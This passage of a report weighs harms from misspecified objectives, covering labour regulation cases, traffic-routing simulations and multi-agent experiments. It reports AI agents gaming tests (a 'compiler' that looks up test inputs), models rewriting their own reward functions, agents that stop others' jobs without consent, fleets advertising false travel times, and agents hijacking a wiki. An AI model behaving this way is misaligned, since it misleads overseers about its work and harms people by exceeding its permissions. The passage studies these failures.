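| France and Amazon's indicators | Data regulator | Fine in 2023, reversed on the indicators later | No lasting ban on the indicators |
| Bologna and Deliveroo's ranking | Unions | Ruling came after the system had gone | Company had already replaced the system |
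| New York City and Starbucks | Workers, then the city | About three years from investigation to settlement | Stricter observance of existing constraints |

No authority in these cases succeeded in making a company adopt a different objective. Washington came closest to trying, and it faced the heaviest burden of proof. The cases that ended in payment, against Starbucks and Deliveroo, concerned rules that an outsider could check against a company's records, for example by counting missing schedules, which requires no knowledge of ergonomics.

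Relying on individual workers to complain has limits. California's 168 reports in the first year came from an industry with more than a thousand covered employers, and workers may stay silent for fear of losing hours. Rhode Island and California both presume that punishing a worker within 90 days of the worker exercising certain rights is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise. Rhode Island also lets workers sue for an order to comply and recover legal costs. In Bologna, the unions could bring the case themselves, so no rider had to risk a lower ranking to challenge the ranking system.

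Slow cases favor whoever benefits from the software's current settings. Amazon compares workers' speeds every week, so it could make more than 150 comparisons in the three years it took to decide the Washington case. A worker who complained at the start may be injured or leave before the case ends. Back pay, as in the Starbucks settlement, compensates workers who have since left, but it cannot undo an injury.

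A law can shift the burden of delay from workers to the employer by requiring changes during an appeal. Washington's safety law does this for serious hazards unless the employer obtains a stay, which temporarily suspends the order. Amazon challenged the procedure in federal court, arguing that the 45 days the appeals board had to decide were too short to prepare an adequate request. Courthouse News reported that the court dismissed the suit because the state also had an interest in safe working conditions. Under such a law, however, an employer may have to slow its work for years because of a citation that a judge later throws out. A judge threw out all four of Washington's citations against Amazon.

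## Tests of learning systems and what they imply for more capable AI

In the disputes described so far, people fought over the software's objective while its capability stayed about the same. Experiments can keep a flawed objective fixed and make the system that pursues it more capable. Some newer experiments use AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks on their own, and measure what happens when many of them share a road, a budget or a calendar.

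### A car that never merges

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. In one of their simulations, cars merge from a ramp onto a highway, with some cars controlled by the program and the rest by a model of human driving. The researchers wanted short commutes, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Programs with small neural networks learned to merge while slowing highway traffic only slightly. Programs with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

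Suppose 20 cars are traveling along the highway at 60 miles per hour, and they slow to 55 when another car merges at 30. The average speed of all 21 cars is then about 54. If the merging car stays parked instead, the average is about 57, even counting the parked car at zero. A system rewarded for average speed therefore scores higher when the car stays parked, even though the person in it never gets to work.

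Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. With five of them, larger networks did worse at the intended goal, and in four of those cases the decline came suddenly, once the network passed a certain size. A city that tested a small version of the merging program would have seen cars merge normally and had no warning that a larger one would fail. The researchers also tried to detect bad programs by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

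One of the traffic rewards counted speed only near the merge. Pan and colleagues compare this kind of error to a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reproduced the merging failure and tested a remedy. In ordinary traffic, high speeds and short commutes go together, because people almost never park on a ramp. Training on speed leads the program into situations where the two come apart. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the program's situations and actions become less like those of ordinary driving:

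score = proxy reward − λ × √D,

where D measures the difference from ordinary driving and λ sets the size of the penalty. Their theory makes λ proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in ordinary driving. A correlation of 0.9 gives a factor of 0.44, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.87, so a looser proxy needs a heavier penalty.

| How the program chose its actions | Commuting cost (thousands, lower is better) |
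|---|---|
| Model of human driving | 2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | 57.38 |
| Trained on average speed with the penalty | 1.15 |
| Trained on the true objective | 0.93 |

Adding the penalty changed the result from disastrous to better than human driving. However, the result in the table uses the best of several values of λ, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true objective. The method also treats existing behavior as the safe starting point. In Leonia, drivers had been cutting through town for decades, so a program that stayed close to ordinary driving would have kept sending them that way.

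### Stronger models and coding tests

Later evidence on capability comes largely from AI systems that write software. Developers often judge such code by whether it passes automated tests, which are a proxy for whether the software works. Passing the tests without doing what the developer wanted is an example of *reward hacking*.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. More capable models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, which seems to contradict the merging experiment.

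This may be partly because the coding agents could read what the developer wanted, whereas the merging program had only its reward. The gap also includes ordinary programming failures, since a weak model that cannot make its features work together scores the same as one that memorizes the tests. Stronger models may therefore simply be better programmers. But at least one agent did memorize the tests, producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

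The gap was larger on bigger tasks. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close it. If people give stronger models larger jobs, the effect of job size on the gap will work against the effect of model strength.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time. The rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on the ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of these. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold more like the one in the merging experiment. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that had also developed a measurable ability to predict what the flawed test would accept.

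Hacking depends on more than a model's capability. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), small models stopped hacking for a while during training, then resumed. They resumed sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count toward training. With easier problems, one model never resumed hacking, though another still did. Chinese delivery riders faced a similar choice when they could not meet deadlines lawfully, which suggests that an unrealistic target can encourage cheating even if the measure itself is sound.

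### Cars that learn their own routes

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers on the roads of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Once the drivers had settled into their habits, the researchers replaced 377 of them with automated cars that learned routes by reinforcement learning. They repeated the experiment with different objectives, including these:

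| What each automated car tried to do | Automated cars' trips | Human drivers' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize its own time | 4.6% shorter | 0.7% longer | 1.0% shorter |
| Minimize its own time and everyone's average, equally weighted | 4.2% shorter | 0.7% longer | 0.9% shorter |
| Minimize everyone's average time | 23.1% longer | 0.3% shorter | 7.1% longer |
| Maximize human drivers' time | 36.3% longer | 5.4% longer | 15.1% longer |

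The selfish cars took the best routes and left some human drivers with worse ones. The loss to human drivers is small, and each figure averages only three runs. The altruistic cars' result is more surprising, and it suggests that a good objective is not enough if the system cannot learn how to pursue it. These cars had the objective that a city might want and still made traffic worse, probably because one car barely changes the average and so gets little information about whether its own choice helped.

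Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* that companies cannot train autonomous vehicles to choose routes using simulation alone, because no accurate model of human route choice exists. Training them on real streets could disrupt traffic while they learn. The researchers call for cautious deployment and for tools to monitor and regulate the routing.

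### A fleet that profits from unpredictable traffic

*Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) studies a future market in which drivers can choose their own route or let a company's automated fleet drive them. The city pays each company in proportion to its number of users. The simulation has 200 drivers, 300 days and two identical roads, each taking 5 × (1 + (q/100)²) minutes when q cars use it.

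An even split gives everyone a ten-minute trip. Suppose nearly everyone has joined the fleet, and the company sends 120 cars down one road and 80 down the other, choosing the crowded road at random each day. The crowded road takes 12.2 minutes and the other takes 8.2. Someone who drives independently has to guess which road is faster, and averages 10.2 minutes.

The company can then use what it knows about its customers to decide who gets which road. Suppose one person finds a minute in an automated car 20% more unpleasant than a minute at the wheel. With evenly split traffic, that person would drive. But if the fleet always gives them the fast road, the 8.2-minute trip feels like 9.8 minutes at the wheel, which is less than the 10.2 minutes they would spend driving. Another person finds automated travel 20% less unpleasant than driving, so 12.2 minutes on the slow road also feel like 9.8.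 Both prefer the fleet, although the average trip has risen from 10 minutes to 10.6.

In the simulation, a single fleet with this kind of random routing attracted more drivers than one that split traffic evenly. With two competing fleets, the results were mixed. Fleets that promised half the achievable travel time did better than those that made honest offers, including when the routing was random.

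*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025), an earlier theoretical paper, describes such congestion as deliberate. The fleet's routing would serve the company's objective, and the misspecification would be in the city's payments, which reward the number of users regardless of the traffic.

The 2026 paper therefore tests a different payment:

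(1 − μ) × market share + μ × (best possible average trip ÷ actual average trip).

When μ is about 0.5, splitting traffic evenly becomes competitive with routing it randomly. The formula still includes only travel time, so keeping a street quiet would require another term or a constraint.

### Fifty agents and an empty road

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two identical roads each day. A road took from 20 minutes when almost empty to 100 when everyone used it, and an even split gave everyone 60. All the agents ran on the same small OpenAI model. They knew their own recent trips and received one of four daily reports:

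| Daily report | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 |

With the warning, about 96% of the agents used the same road, apparently because they expected others to rush to the empty one. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by being the only one to switch. The crowding lasted for all 100 rounds.

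An even split is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum on these roads, so agents that pursued their own interests well would have averaged 60 minutes. Selfish routing therefore does not explain the result. The agents had a suitable objective but all made the same mistake at the same time.

Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people usually followed the advice and others usually avoided it, which kept the roads roughly balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to use the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes. The agents averaged 80, so here the software harmed its own users.

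The warning's effect varied by model, adding only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the warning, the original model's average fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75 when it could reason before answering. But agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess each other.

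Making the agents less alike can help. With 20 agents, the average was 65 minutes when five were warned and the rest were given yesterday's travel times, compared with 71 when all of them got the travel times. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave each agent in groups of nine a different number in its prompt. The average number of jobs completed, out of eight, rose from 6.0 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. The numbers had no effect on a third model.

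### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with teams in which each person had their own agent. It used five models and 77 scenarios involving a shared computing budget, a queue of software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group meals or trips. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

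| Task and measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Software queue: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls: successful bookings | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call: successful bookings | 83% | 71% |

For group meals and trips, the single agent honored one person's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

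The clinic is the closest of these to shift scheduling. Its calendar was full, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. A booking succeeded only if the urgent patient was seen in time and the routine patient got a new appointment, so the measure included the person who lost a slot. When facts arrived over several calls, some agent had all of them in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's team missed, so lack of information was often not the problem. Across all its misses, the team often offered the urgent patient a later day instead of moving a routine patient.

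In the computing-budget tests, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total value, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have approved of the interference. A group total can also hide inactive agents, which were more common in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

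A single agent may not be fairer to people outside the group. In the Bay Area simulation, coordinating all drivers to save fuel put more traffic on residential streets than letting each driver pick the fastest route. The agent in *Worse Together* also had access to every user's request. In practice, someone would have to run such a system and decide whose request comes first.

### Would the same harms follow from more capable AI?

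One reason to expect similar harms from more capable AI is that some people would still be left out. Giving every driver a better agent doesn't help a resident who isn't traveling. The company would still earn its money from drivers and would still have to give something up to change its objective. Corrections would also remain slow, and a system that learns every day could change its methods many times before a case like Washington's against Amazon ended.

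A stronger optimizer can also find harmful options that a weaker one misses. Small networks, for example, never learned the advantage of parking on the ramp. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a general reason to expect this when resources are limited and the objective omits something important. The fleet simulations also show that a company with good enough software can profit by inconveniencing people who are not its customers.

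Today's routing engines have no model of the people who correct them and do not resist correction. When Leonia closed its streets and Waze updated the map, the routes changed. Where correction was difficult, it was because companies and their lawyers resisted it. These cases are therefore not direct evidence that an AI system would try to keep its objective.

Unlike routing engines, some language models can predict what an evaluator will accept. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models trained on progressively easier-to-game tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of trials. Further training did not eliminate the behavior. According to the review, the main uncertainty is whether models would do such things outside artificial conditions. Paliskara and colleagues cite real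 incidents of misbehavior, including one in which a group of AI agents hijacked a public wiki. That is evidence of harm outside an experiment, but not of a system defending its objective.

Another objection is that many of the harms were known trade-offs. Amazon's leaders refused changes that their own researchers had recommended, which is evidence of the company's priorities rather than of software that failed to reflect them. This weakens the analogy with an AI system that acts against its operator's intentions. But it does not make the harm less likely to continue, because a more capable system that carried out the same priorities could cause more of it.

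A more capable system could also consider more people's interests. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes CityNav, in which one language-model agent spreads traffic across a city's regions and others choose the roads within each region. Training combines a reward for each vehicle's trip with a shared reward for traffic as a whole. On maps of up to 1.6 million roads, CityNav outperformed nine other methods. But both rewards concern only vehicles. Neither includes a term for noise outside bedrooms, though the system could presumably handle one.

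The analogy is therefore stronger for operators than for machines. Companies' reasons for leaving people out don't depend on how capable the software is. Whether greater capability makes a flawed objective more harmful seems to depend on the system. It did in several of Pan and colleagues' simulations, but the coding results are mixed.

### Incomplete contracts and power

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. Contracts cannot specify the right behavior in every situation, so people rely on law, custom and shared understanding to fill the gaps. A shop assistant told to unload boxes quickly knows not to stack them against the fire exit. The paper proposes research on AI systems that could fill the gaps in their objectives in a similar way.

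This describes the car on the ramp well. Almost any human driver would have known that the point of faster traffic is to get people to work. The description also suggests why a written specification might help coding agents, and why engineers should not expect to list every exception in advance.

The objection is that many objectives are incomplete because the people who set them benefit from the omission. An employer may know what an unstable schedule does to a cashier and still give labor cost the highest weight. A more accurate model of that harm would not change the weight. A resident of a side street doesn't even have a contract with the navigation company. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count others affected by a system among the people whose values matter, but their definition gives those people no way to enforce their interests.

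The fleet simulations support this objection. Nothing is missing from the software's instructions, and the remedy is for the city to change how it pays the company.

Still, the outside structure includes laws that weaker parties could never have negotiated. An AI scheduler that followed those laws might refuse to record a late change as voluntary when the manager had requested it. This would protect workers, but only as far as the law does. Incomplete contracting better explains oversights, while power better explains the harms that continued after the operator knew about them. More capable AI might therefore reduce oversights without reducing the harms that operators already know about.

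### Which remedies have support from deployed systems

**Constraints** have the best support. Turn bans reduced cut-through traffic in Bellevue, and the scheduling law in Los Angeles made short notice less common. Constraints can also work on AI agents. In the clinic experiment, the researchers told agents not to substitute anything for a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%. The single agent without those instructions had a success rate of 84%.

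Constraints can also limit how much harm a system shifts from one place to another. Li and Ke (2026), in *SimTIO*, used language models to propose changes to traffic signals, speed limits and routes. A simulator rejected any plan that raised delay across the network by more than 1% or time lost on neighboring roads by more than 5%. If no plan passed every check, the system changed nothing. It found an acceptable improvement in 13 of 15 cases and cut time lost at the ten worst bottlenecks by an average of 9%, although it did not significantly outperform simpler search methods. The limits protected drivers on neighboring roads but not the people living there. As Laidlaw and colleagues point out, constraints move the difficulty from designing a good reward to designing good constraints.

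**Uncertainty about the objective** has much weaker support. In this approach, a system considers several possible objectives and avoids actions that would be bad under some of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as a training method that uses several reward models or an objective meant to work across many possible rewards. Google's learned route scores are a loosely related example in everyday use, but the company infers them from drivers alone.

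On the side street from the earlier example, the best number of cars was 700 − 20h, where h is the harm per car in minutes. A planner who thinks h is equally likely to be 0 or 35 would use the average, 17.5, and send 350 cars. Uncertainty helps residents only if someone has included harm to them among the possibilities. A planner who is uncertain only about drivers' tastes would never consider h.

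**Published statements of what a system optimizes** make the system easier to check. California could fine Amazon for failing to give workers written quotas, but the fine did not lower the quotas. Publication can also let readers catch mistakes. The printed formula for CityNav's per-vehicle reward rises with trip time, so taken literally it favors slow trips. This is probably a slip in the paper, since the system did well. To catch a fleet that advertises impossible travel times, someone would also need to compare the statement with actual trips.

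**Review by affected people** has stopped at least one harmful plan, but there is little evidence that it produces better ones. Families in Boston forced the district to withdraw its school timetable after a consultation about general goals had failed to reveal their objections. The European Union's rules on consulting platform workers are too new to judge.

An experiment with AI agents placing group orders suggests that, for such a review to work, someone must read the objections before the decision takes effect. The person's request had almost always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but the agent often committed before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honored the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. An operator could similarly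 hold back a new timetable or work rate until someone with the authority to change it has read the objections.
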